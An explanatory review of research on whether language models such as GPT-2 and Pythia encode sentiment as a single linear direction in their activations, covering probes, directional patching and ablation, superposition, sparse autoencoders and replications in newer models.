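# Whether language models represent sentiment as a linear direction that sparse dictionaries can recover

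## What it means to represent sentiment as a direction

Sentiment is the attitude a text expresses towards its subject, and polarity is whether that attitude is positive, as in "a wonderful film", or negative, as in "a dreadful film". Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of a text. They aren't explicitly taught sentiment during this training, but polarity helps them predict. For example, after "I hated every minute, and the acting was", the word "awful" is a better guess than "superb". So a model has to keep some record of polarity. Much of the research on how models record it uses two families of small, openly available models, GPT-2 from OpenAI and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The best-known answer is that the record lies along a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

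### The residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so after any layer the vector at a token equals the original plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

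The stream holds a vector of fixed width for each token, with 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, one of the smallest Pythia models, and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. There is no reason to expect any one of those numbers to hold sentiment. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate the matrices that connect to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. The individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and anyone looking for sentiment has to consider every direction in which the vector could point.

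Call one such direction s, a vector of length one, and call the residual stream at one token h. The dot product h·s measures how far h reaches along s, and Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, call that number the sentiment activation. Here is a made-up case with three coordinates instead of 512, and s = (0.6, 0.8, 0):

- "great": h = (2, 1, 5), so h·s = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0
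- "dreadful": h = (−1, −2, 5), so h·s = −0.6 − 1.6 + 0 = −2.2
- "table": h = (0.8, −0.6, 5), so h·s = 0.48 − 0.48 + 0 = 0

The third coordinate could represent grammar, topic or anything else, and it doesn't affect h·s. In a real model, the vectors may all be offset from the origin, so neutral sentiment need not correspond to h·s = 0. We therefore compare a sentiment activation with a threshold or an average.

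### Three claims about a sentiment direction

The statement that a model represents sentiment as a direction can mean any of three things, each requiring more evidence than the last.

1. Polarity is readable. A linear probe, meaning a linear classifier trained with labels, can tell positive text from negative by looking at h.
2. The direction is general. One and the same s separates positive from negative across different tasks and kinds of text.
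3. The model uses the direction. If one changes h along s, the output changes as it would if the polarity of the text had changed.

A probe computes w·h + b, with w and b fitted to the labels, and converts the result into a probability that the text is positive. Dividing w by its length gives a candidate for s. A high score on new examples shows little more than that polarity can be read from h, because fitting can use anything in h that correlates with the labels. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the example of a collection in which French texts are disproportionately about men, so a probe for gender could partly detect French. Similarly, if most of the bad reviews in a training set were of horror films, a sentiment probe could rely on signs of horror, and it would then do worse on restaurant reviews.

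Linear structure in language can look stronger on one benchmark than on another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly solved 75% of analogy puzzles ("a is to b as c is to what?") by adding and subtracting vectors, but solved under 30% on a larger benchmark of the same kind.

A model does not necessarily use everything that a probe can read. Linear probes can read a broad range of input properties even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They also report an experiment on single neurons in Pythia models that respond to French text. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.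 In the larger model, then, finding a neuron that detects French is weak evidence that the model depends on it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between formation and use. A probe tests whether a readable representation forms between the input and h, while use concerns what happens between h and the output. A direction could even generalize to every text and still be a by-product that no later layer uses.

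An experiment is still needed to show that a model uses a direction from which sentiment can be read. Park and colleagues prove that three meanings of "linear representation" are equivalent under a suitable definition of angles: the differences within matched pairs such as "king" and "queen" all point the same way, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector changes the concept and leaves others alone. But the proof concerns the last layer, just before the output, as Lee and colleagues object, whereas experiments on sentiment find that probes and interventions work best in the middle layers.

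Researchers often compare two candidate sentiment directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. But Park and colleagues show that one can stretch and skew the final-layer vectors and compensate in the output matrix. This changes the angles between directions but not the model's predictions. A high cosine is therefore useful evidence that two methods have found the same thing, but a matching effect on the model's output is stronger evidence.

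### Patching and ablation

To test use, one has to interfere with the model while it runs. Two interventions do most of the work, and both rely on the fact that any h splits into a part along s, which is (h·s)s, and a remainder. Directional patching swaps the part along s for the corresponding part from another input:

h_patched = h − (h·s)s + (h′·s)s

Here h′ is the residual stream at the matching token of a text with the opposite polarity. In the toy example, patching "great" with the value from "dreadful" changes its sentiment activation from 2.0 to −2.2 and gives the vector (−0.52, −2.36, 5). The third coordinate does not change. The model continues its computation from the altered vector, and the experimenter checks whether it now predicts as if the text had said "dreadful".

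Directional ablation removes the part along s and puts nothing in its place:

h_ablated = h − (h·s)s

That turns the vector for "great" into (0.8, −0.6, 5), the same vector as for "table". A common variant uses the average value over a dataset instead of zero, since the model may never produce zero on its own.

Patching tests whether changing the value along s is enough to shift the output from one polarity towards the other. Ablation tests whether the model relies on that value to answer correctly, because a model that also represents polarity elsewhere will still answer correctly without it. A direction may pass one test and fail the other. Both tests need a control, usually the same edit along a random direction, since a crude enough edit could disrupt the model's output for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

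The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's score for positive answer words minus its score for negative ones. Tigges and colleagues average it over several words of each kind. It is more sensitive to small effects than accuracy, because an edit can make "terrible" much more likely without making it the top prediction.

Another method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from some direction s, patches along it, measures the effect on the logit difference, and adjusts s by gradient descent to maximize that effect. It can also search for a plane or a larger subspace when a line seems too narrow. A direction found this way should affect the logit difference on the prompts used to find it, so testing it on a different sort of prompt is more informative.

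### The linear representation hypothesis

Why expect sentiment to have a direction in the first place? The expectation comes from a broader conjecture, the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put into its current form. A feature, in their loose sense, is a property of the input that a network picks out. The hypothesis is that each feature has a direction, and that when several features are present the activation is a weighted sum of their directions:

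h ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

Each x is the strength of one feature, and each d is that feature's direction. The model can compute a feature's strength from the text in an arbitrarily complicated way, but the vector must depend linearly on that strength. If the hypothesis holds for sentiment, polarity is one of the features in this sum, and s is its direction.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are represented as directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT-2 small arranges the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. The choice of labels can also change the result of a test. Linear probes on a small model trained on moves of the board game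 Othello reached 62–75% accuracy when the labels were black and white stones, which looks like evidence against a linear representation. When the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone making a claim of this kind to name the model, layer, feature and data, and to say whether the claim concerns formation or use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. "GPT-2 has a sentiment direction" is too vague to test until it is narrowed to something like "a line in the sixth layer of GPT-2 small separates positive from negative film reviews with at most 10% error."

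### Superposition

A space of 512 dimensions has room for exactly 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model surely has a use for more features than that. The proposed way out is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. The price is interference. If other features have directions that are not quite perpendicular to s, then h·s contains more than sentiment:

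h·s = x_sentiment + x₁(d₁·s) + x₂(d₂·s) + …

Every other feature present in an input adds error to the reading in proportion to its overlap with s. The total error is small when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because few are then present at once.

Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely present, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows theoretically that the number of storable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when each feature must be recoverable with a linear readout.

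A smaller example from Shi and colleagues stores two on-or-off features in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h means the first feature is on, and a negative h means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel out. A readout that can set negative numbers to zero recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare, but a purely linear readout never accounts for more than half the variance of either, however rare they are. A poor linear probe score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

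Superposition makes it hard to list a model's features. Principal component analysis and similar methods return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few. But the sparsity that limits interference between features also offers a way to separate them. If only a handful of features are present at any token, one can search for a large dictionary of directions from which a few entries at a time are enough to reconstruct each h. The search needs no labels and no prior idea of what the features are, so the dictionary may or may not include a direction for sentiment.

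### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to copy activations through a wide layer in which few units are active. In the form used by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, it works in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder subtracts an offset b_dec from the activation h, multiplies by the matrix W_enc and adds a second offset b_enc. ReLU then sets every negative number to zero, which gives a list of numbers z. The decoder multiplies z by W_dec and adds b_dec back to produce the reconstruction ĥ. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has an activation value (its number in z) and a decoder vector (its column in W_dec), so ĥ is b_dec plus the sum of the decoder vectors weighted by their activation values. Since ReLU never returns a negative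 number, a single latent cannot represent both ends of a sentiment axis, and a dictionary would need a latent for each half.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make this loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared error penalizes a bad copy, and the L1 penalty, the sum of activation values, penalizes using many latents or using them strongly. λ sets the relative weight of the two. The decoder vectors normally have length one. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that without this rule, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values in z and lengthening the vectors to match. They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues worked on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

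Solving the dictionary problem exactly is computationally infeasible, and an SAE only approximates a solution. Bricken and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself could not access, while an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's MLP layers.

The loss has no term for sentiment or for the model's output. Squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much the model relies on it. Shi and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token of the text barely changed the output. An SAE also trained to preserve the output used two. For sentiment, the worrying case would be the opposite mismatch, where a direction matters a great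 deal to the output but accounts for little of the variance.

As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks all activation values, including those of latents that should be active. The TopK variant removes the penalty. For each input, it keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. Papers call this number L0 and report its average for SAEs with an L1 penalty. Lowering L0 shortens the description of each input but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

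Some latents stop firing on any input, and they tend to stay dead because training then has hardly any way to correct them. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such latents to point toward activations that the SAE reconstructed poorly. According to Shi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found in their TopK work that up to 90% of latents in very wide dictionaries were dead without countermeasures. A better starting point for the encoder and an extra loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. A dictionary can therefore have fewer usable directions than latents.

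### The test data and the disputes

Much of the evidence on sentiment comes from English film reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains 10,662 single-sentence reviews. Human annotators labelled each sentence and every phrase in it, so researchers can compare the polarity of a phrase with that of its words. The IMDB dataset, as Tigges and colleagues use it, contains 25,000 labelled reviews from the Internet Movie Database. Most are several sentences long, so they can be used to test whether a finding about words and phrases also holds for whole documents.

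Tigges and colleagues are the main proponents of the view that a single direction mostly captures how models represent sentiment, which they base on interventions as well as probes. Others think the direction is real but only part of the representation. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, looks for differences that depend on how a text uses sentiment and that a shared direction would miss. On dictionaries, some researchers report that SAEs recover sentiment without labels, and others that SAEs lose part of it or scatter it over many latents. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as recovering a direction and what negated phrases such as "not good" show, since "good" is positive but the phrase is not. A dictionary could contain a latent that points along s, or a few latents that together predict polarity, or neither and still preserve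 the model's behaviour.

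## The case that sentiment is one direction

### The sentiment neuron

The idea that a language model might store sentiment in a single number predates GPT-2. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, a kind of language model that was common before transformers. A recurrent network reads text one piece at a time, and at each step it updates a list of numbers that holds everything it retains. Theirs had a single layer of 4,096 units. They trained it for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English is usually one character.

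The researchers then ran the sentences of SST through the trained network and fitted a logistic regression to its final state. The regression classified 91.8% of sentences correctly, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. A few hundred labelled sentences were enough to beat every earlier result. The regression had an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. The penalty helped when labels were scarce, as one would expect if most of the 4,096 units were irrelevant to sentiment. The researchers inspected the weights and found one unit that tracked sentiment almost by itself. On IMDB, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

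Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. Setting it to 1 produced favourable reviews, and setting it to −1 produced unfavourable ones, though these sometimes contained a favourable sentence. They suspect this is because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

The network did less well away from product reviews. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only counts of short word sequences. The researchers attribute this to training on product reviews, which gave the network little chance to learn about hospitality or atmosphere, and to reading byte by byte, which made it focus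 on the last few sentences. So the unit was an excellent summary of what the network had learned about sentiment, but some of that was specific to products.

A single unit is a special case of a direction, where s has a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others. Radford and colleagues suggest that their network may have learned to use a single unit because its gates act on each coordinate separately. In a transformer's residual stream, the corresponding direction would probably involve hundreds of coordinates.

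### Five ways of finding a direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues searched for a linear sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia. They revised the study for the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2024 and added more model families.

The task was meant to be so simple that even the smallest models could do it by predicting the next word. The toy prompts all follow one template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb vary but always agree in polarity. The prompts use eight verbs and 85 adjectives, 55 for finding the direction and 30 for testing it. The logit difference compares five positive completions, such as "great" and "perfect", with five negative ones, such as "terrible" and "awful". Some of the test adjectives have only a faint polarity in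 a film review, such as "modern" and "crisp", which are listed as positive, and "ancient" and "noisy", which are listed as negative.

To find the direction, they took the residual stream at the adjective. The words before it are the same in every prompt, and GPT-2 and Pythia can't look ahead, so any difference between the vectors at that position comes from the adjective itself. They then applied five methods to the same vectors:

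- Mean difference subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones.
- K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters without seeing their labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's.
- Logistic regression trains a linear probe on the labels and takes its weight vector, scaled to length one.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the vectors vary most, again without labels.
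- DAS searches for the direction whose patching has the largest effect on the logit difference. It is the only one of the five that consults the model's output.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 (DAS and k-means) to 0.99 (logistic regression and mean difference). None of the five had a cosine similarity above 0.024 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy approximations of one direction.

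The agreement is far beyond chance, but a cosine of 0.73 still corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees, and only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The five methods also use the same data. In a list of only strongly positive and strongly negative adjectives, polarity is likely to be the largest difference, so even a method without labels will probably find it. In the first layer, the vector at an adjective is still close to a representation of the word alone. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the direction means anything for other words or for whole sentences.

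### Does the direction fit other words and ordinary text?

One test fitted k-means on the training adjectives and used it to sort other words. In layers 1 to 9 of GPT-2 small, it sorted held-out adjectives and verbs with 100% accuracy. The result for verbs is weaker evidence than it seems, because each verb follows an adjective of the same polarity and attention could have carried that polarity forward. Before the first attention layer, accuracy on verbs was 83.3%.

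A harder test used adverbs in a different template, about a traveller who walks to a destination in some manner and then feels a certain way. Accuracy was 50% before the first layer, rose to 84.2% in layer 6 and fell in later layers. In GPT-2 medium it reached 94.7% in layer 11 but stayed near 50% in many earlier layers. So the direction carries over to a new kind of word, but only in some layers.

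For ordinary text, the researchers used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training data. They computed the sentiment activation of its tokens in the first layer of GPT-2 small, divided the range into 20 equal intervals and sampled 20 tokens from each. GPT-4 then labelled each token as positive, neutral or negative, using about 20 tokens of context. Most tokens at one end of the range were negative, most at the other end were positive, and most in the wide middle were neutral.

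They also used the direction as a classifier, labelling the top 0.1% of sentiment activations positive and the bottom 0.1% negative. In the 2023 version, these labels agreed with GPT-4's between 78% (k-means) and 89% (logistic regression) of the time, depending on how the direction was found. The 2024 version also allowed GPT-4 to answer "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", and agreement ranged from 80.8% to 90.5%. DAS fell from second place in the 2023 version to last in the 2024 version. The 2024 version also reports the same five accuracies for Pythia-2.8b as for GPT-2 small, which looks like a copying error, so I would count them as evidence about only one model.

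These figures cover only the most extreme tokens, about two in a thousand, and Tigges and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels only cursorily by hand. At the extremes, the direction corresponds to sentiment. In the middle, a token's exact position is a poor guide to its sentiment, because neutral words spread over a wide range of activations where one might expect a gradual change from mildly negative to mildly positive words. The researchers take this as a sign of superposition, with other features shifting the activation of words that have no sentiment.

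More surprisingly, a direction that k-means found from English adjectives in layer 7 of Pythia-1.4b also gave sensible readings on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. Nothing comparable appeared in the first couple of layers of the Pythia models, probably because their tokenizer splits French words into fragments that the model first has to recombine. This is an impression from coloured text, not a measurement, but it suggests that the direction in the middle layers represents more than a list of English words.

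### Moving the output along the direction

The tests so far show that one can read polarity from the direction. To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues first added multiples of it to the first layer of GPT-2 small while the model continued an enthusiastic film review. As they moved the activations further in the negative direction, the continuations became steadily more negative and stayed reasonably coherent. They were wary of relying on this result because large additions can push activations outside the range the model normally produces.

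Directional patching avoids part of that problem, because each value it inserts along the direction comes from a real input. They patched Pythia-1.4b at the adjective and the verb of toy prompts with held-out adjectives, then tried the same directions on phrases from the test portion of SST. They dropped the 17% of phrases that the model misclassified and matched positive phrases with negative ones of the same token length, to make sentiment words more likely to line up, which left 460 pairs. The model had to complete "Review Sentiment:" with "Positive" or "Negative", and the patch swapped the sentiment activations within each pair in a single layer.

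| Direction | Toy outputs flipped | Toy change in logit difference | SST outputs flipped | SST change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 100.0% | 109.8% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 95.5% | 110.4% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5% | 110.2% | 39.4% | 35.9% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 71.1% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 73.9% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
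| K-means | 72.7% | 67.2% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 62.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A 100% change in the logit difference reverses its sign but keeps its size, so a 50% change brings it to zero. On SST examples, the DAS direction changed the logit difference by 47% on average and reversed its sign in about half of them. The logistic regression direction changed it by 31% and reversed its sign in only about one in six.

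Even the weakest method did far better than a random direction. K-means used neither labels nor the model's output, yet its direction reversed almost three quarters of the toy predictions. That is good evidence that the model uses something close to this direction when it completes the toy prompts. On SST, the results depend heavily on the method. DAS, which learned its direction from the toy prompts by maximizing the effect of patching, reached 53.5%, while the other four methods stayed below 18%. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit, but overfitting to the toy prompts should have lowered its score on SST. Each percentage is the best across all layers, so all of them are slightly inflated.

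On SST, patching worked best near the middle of the models. If the direction were only a property of individual words, we would expect patching to work best in the first layer, where the vectors are closest to the words, or in the last, where they are closest to the output. Tigges and colleagues speculate that models form abstract concepts in their middle layers and that sentiment is one of them.

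### One dimension or several?

A single direction can work even if sentiment has more than one dimension. The researchers raise the possibility that they had found only the main component of several directions, each used for a different sort of sentiment task. DAS can test this directly because it can search for a plane or a larger subspace as easily as for a line.

Every line lies in some plane, so the best plane should do at least as well as the best line on the prompts used for the search. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of dimensions, and the fit to the toy film reviews kept improving, as expected. The score on a different toy task, short stories about a character's mood, did not improve. In Pythia-1.4b, two dimensions flipped fewer SST outputs than one (49.0% against 53.5%), and three flipped fewer still (39.4%).

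A plane can do worse than a line, even one it contains, because the second dimension gives the search more room to overfit and patching replaces everything in the plane. Suppose that dimension distinguishes the particular adjectives in the toy prompts, and patching it nudges the answer in the right direction there. The search will keep it. But on a real review the same dimension holds other information, so patching it overwrites part of the original phrase with unrelated information from the other phrase. The search may also tilt the whole plane towards peculiarities of the toy prompts, so that it no longer contains the best line.

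The drop from 100% to 95.5% on the toy prompts themselves deserves little weight. All the toy percentages are multiples of 1/22, which suggests a test set of only about 22 prompts, so the drop would be one prompt.

The test is evidence only that the part of sentiment which carries over from toy film reviews to other texts is close to one-dimensional. The toy prompts all express a plain verdict on a film in nearly identical words, so the test can't detect any second dimension they don't involve, such as one for sarcasm.

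There is also an ambiguity in what counts as one direction. A model might have a single axis with "positive" at one end and "negative" at the other, or it might have one direction for positive sentiment and another for negative. Tigges and colleagues argue that this distinction is not well defined. They found a separate direction for emotional charge, along which loaded words of either polarity differ from neutral ones. Call it x, and call the sentiment direction y. Then

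p = x + y is a direction for positive sentiment, and n = x − y is one for negative sentiment.

One can also recover x = (p + n)/2 and y = (p − n)/2 from p and n, so both pairs describe the same plane. The claim that sentiment is a single direction therefore means that one line in this plane distinguishes positive words from negative ones, while the other dimension measures only how loaded a word is.

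### Removing the direction

Tigges and colleagues also ablated the DAS direction in Pythia-2.8b, using SST sentences with at least one comma. At every token and in every layer, they replaced the component along this direction with its average over the dataset, so that it was the same for all sentences and no later layer could restore the difference. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, and the logit difference shrank by 71%. Ablating random directions changed both by less than 1%.

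Accuracy starts at 100% because the researchers kept only the film-review sentences that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly. It could only fall from there, and even a small disturbance could change the classification of a sentence that the model had got right by a narrow margin. The control with random directions is therefore important, because it shows that removing an arbitrary dimension changes hardly any classifications.

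Since guessing between two answers gives 50%, the model had 50 points of above-chance accuracy to lose. It lost 38 of them:

(100 − 62) / (100 − 50) = 0.76

This is where the 2023 version gets its statement that 76% of above-chance accuracy depends on the direction. The researchers then repeated the ablation at the commas only and left every other token alone. Accuracy fell to 82%:

(100 − 82) / (100 − 50) = 0.36

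Removing the sentiment activations at the commas eliminated 36% of above-chance accuracy. This accounts for 18 of the 38 percentage points lost in total, or nearly half.

Tigges and colleagues also replaced the entire vector at each comma with the average comma vector, which removes everything specific to that comma. Accuracy fell by 19 points, compared with 18 when they removed only the direction s. Nearly all the information Pythia-2.8b uses from commas to classify a review therefore seems to lie along s.

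Most SST reviews are single sentences, so the 2024 version added a test on longer texts. The researchers ablated the DAS direction at every token and layer on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative IMDB reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% of above-chance accuracy. A direction derived from single adjectives in one fixed sentence thus accounts for most of the model's success on whole reviews. This is probably the strongest single result for the one-direction view.

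### How sentiment collects at commas and periods

A comma can carry sentiment because attention moves information between tokens. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to all earlier tokens. These weights are called the attention pattern. The head then adds up information from those tokens, called their value vectors, in proportion to the weights. A head can therefore copy polarity from "loves" to a later comma, and a head in a later layer can copy it from the comma. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif and compare it to BERT, an earlier Google language model whose designers added a special token to collect information for classification. Nobody designed such a token for GPT-2 and Pythia, but punctuation came to serve the same purpose during training.

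The pattern was first noticed in GPT-2 small. When the model predicts the verdict of a toy film review, some heads read polarity directly from the adjective and the verb. But two heads in layer 7 copy the polarity to the last occurrence of "movie", where heads in layers 8 and 9 read it.

Mood stories allow a closer look because they give the model more to keep track of. In these stories, one character hates parties and avoids them, another named Jack loves parties and joins them, and both are invited to a gala. The prompt ends with "Jack feels very", and the model must choose between "excited" and "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do this. The attention heads that mattered most attended from the repeated name and the word "feels" to the comma after "Jack loves parties".

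Attention to a comma doesn't prove that the model uses the information stored there, so the researchers patched in value vectors from a story with the preferences swapped. They kept the attention patterns fixed so that the model couldn't respond by attending to different tokens. Patching all the value vectors changed the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the phrases before the commas, with the punctuation held at its original values, changed it by 38%. Patching only the commas and periods changed it by 37%. So about half of the effect of "loves parties" or "hates parties" on the answer passed through punctuation marks, which have no polarity of their own.

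The periods' share of the effect grows as more text follows them. In another version of the stories, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences after each preference, about hats and bicycle rides, and compared the effect of patching the periods with the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio of the periods' effect to the phrases' effect was 0.29 with no extra text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18, and 1.15 with 22. These are four measurements on one template, and the researchers call them a first step. If the trend holds for longer texts, a method that looks for sentiment only at emotionally loaded words would miss much of what the model uses.

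The punctuation results also suggest that s does more than separate positive adjectives from negative ones, theples from which the researchers derived it. A comma is the same token in a good review and a bad one, so if removing s at commas does so much damage, the model must be using the same direction to represent the polarity of the preceding text.

### Other model families

The 2024 version repeated some of these experiments in Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Stability AI's StableLM and Mistral-7b. The punctuation experiment is the most widely replicated, with results in six more models. The table gives the change in the logit difference on the mood stories.

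| Model | All value vectors patched | Phrases only | Commas and periods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% |
| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% |
| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% |

Punctuation matters in every model, and in Mistral-7b it matters far more than the phrases do. The separate effects of patching the phrases and the punctuation add up to the effect of patching everything only in Pythia-2.8b. In Qwen-7b they add up to 68%, compared with 145% from patching everything, so much of the effect there appears only when the phrases and the punctuation change together.

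The agreement between methods replicated less well. In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, cosines between the five directions were between 0.70 and 0.999, much as in GPT-2 small. In Gemma-2B they ranged from 0.46 to 0.85, and in StableLM-3B the DAS and k-means directions had a cosine of 0.30. That is well above the 0.02 or so for random directions, but it is hard to call the two noisy copies of each other. Cosines aren't decisive, since directions at different angles can have similar effects. In StableLM, k-means still agreed with GPT-4 on 77.7% of extreme tokens, but logistic regression reached 90.7%, so the choice of method matters more in some models than the GPT-2 results suggest.

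When patched on SST, Gemma-2B and Qwen-1.8B showed the same pattern as the Pythia models, with the best results near the middle layers. StableLM appears only in the cosine comparison and the token labelling. The large drops from ablation on SST and IMDB come from Pythia-2.8b alone.

### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly used their own data and methods to look for sentiment directions in newer models. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) trained probes on the layers of Meta's Llama models and found binary polarity most concentrated in the middle layers, where the probes detected sentiment up to 14% more accurately than prompting the same models did. The last token was not consistently the best place to read it. Both findings fit the Pythia results, in which the representation was clearest halfway through the model and appeared at several points in the text. However,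 probes can't show whether a model uses the representation, so these findings confirm only the first part of the case.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* tested whether a shared sentiment direction carries over to new events. GPT-4o wrote up 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one, in four tones and for four audiences. The researchers averaged the positive-minus-negative differences over 155 events to get the shared direction, then compared it with two averages from 33 held-out events, one over all four tones and the other over all four audiences. The median cosine was between 0.953 and 0.975 in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, so on average, sentiment points almost the same way in the new events as in the old ones. Because each average mixes four styles, these cosines don't show whether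 formal sentiment points the same way as casual sentiment. The differences for single events align much less closely with the shared direction.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) tests whether language models use a sentiment direction. It derives the direction without sentiment labels, from the names of nine emotions and about 50 short narrative paragraphs for each. Removing this direction lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points across three models, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. The largest drop is close to the 38 points that Pythia-2.8b lost on SST, but the smallest shows the risk of generalizing from one model. Either the model with the smallest drop could get polarity from elsewhere, or the emotion paragraphs didn't yield the direction it relies on.

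Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, clearly replicated the steering result in two newer, small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They took the mean difference between positive and negative texts as the sentiment direction, added or subtracted it at 5% of the size of each activation, and measured the shift in the log-probability of "positive" relative to "negative". On SST-2, the two-class version of SST, the shift was 1.19 in the smaller model and 2.33 in the larger, compared with 0.22 and 0.47 for the strongest of 50 random directions. The gap was narrower on tweets, at 0.40 against 0.19 in the smaller model and 1.31 against 0.59 in the larger, but the sentiment direction again had the largest effect of any they tried.

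Khan and colleagues' ablation results are weaker, and they show a problem with the usual control. The researchers removed a seven-dimensional space spanned by eight emotion directions, which contained between 41% and 59% of the squared length of the sentiment direction. Accuracy on tweets fell by more than 9 points in both models, against less than 1 point for random seven-dimensional spaces. But activations have much more of their size in the emotion space than in a random one, so removing the emotion space disturbs the model more, whatever that space represents. In the smaller model, this removed 4.66% of the squared size of the activations, against 0.77% for a random space. When the researchers scaled the removal down to match the random one, the extra loss on tweets shrank to 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. On SST-2 it was 0.66 and 0.57 points, neither statistically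 significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

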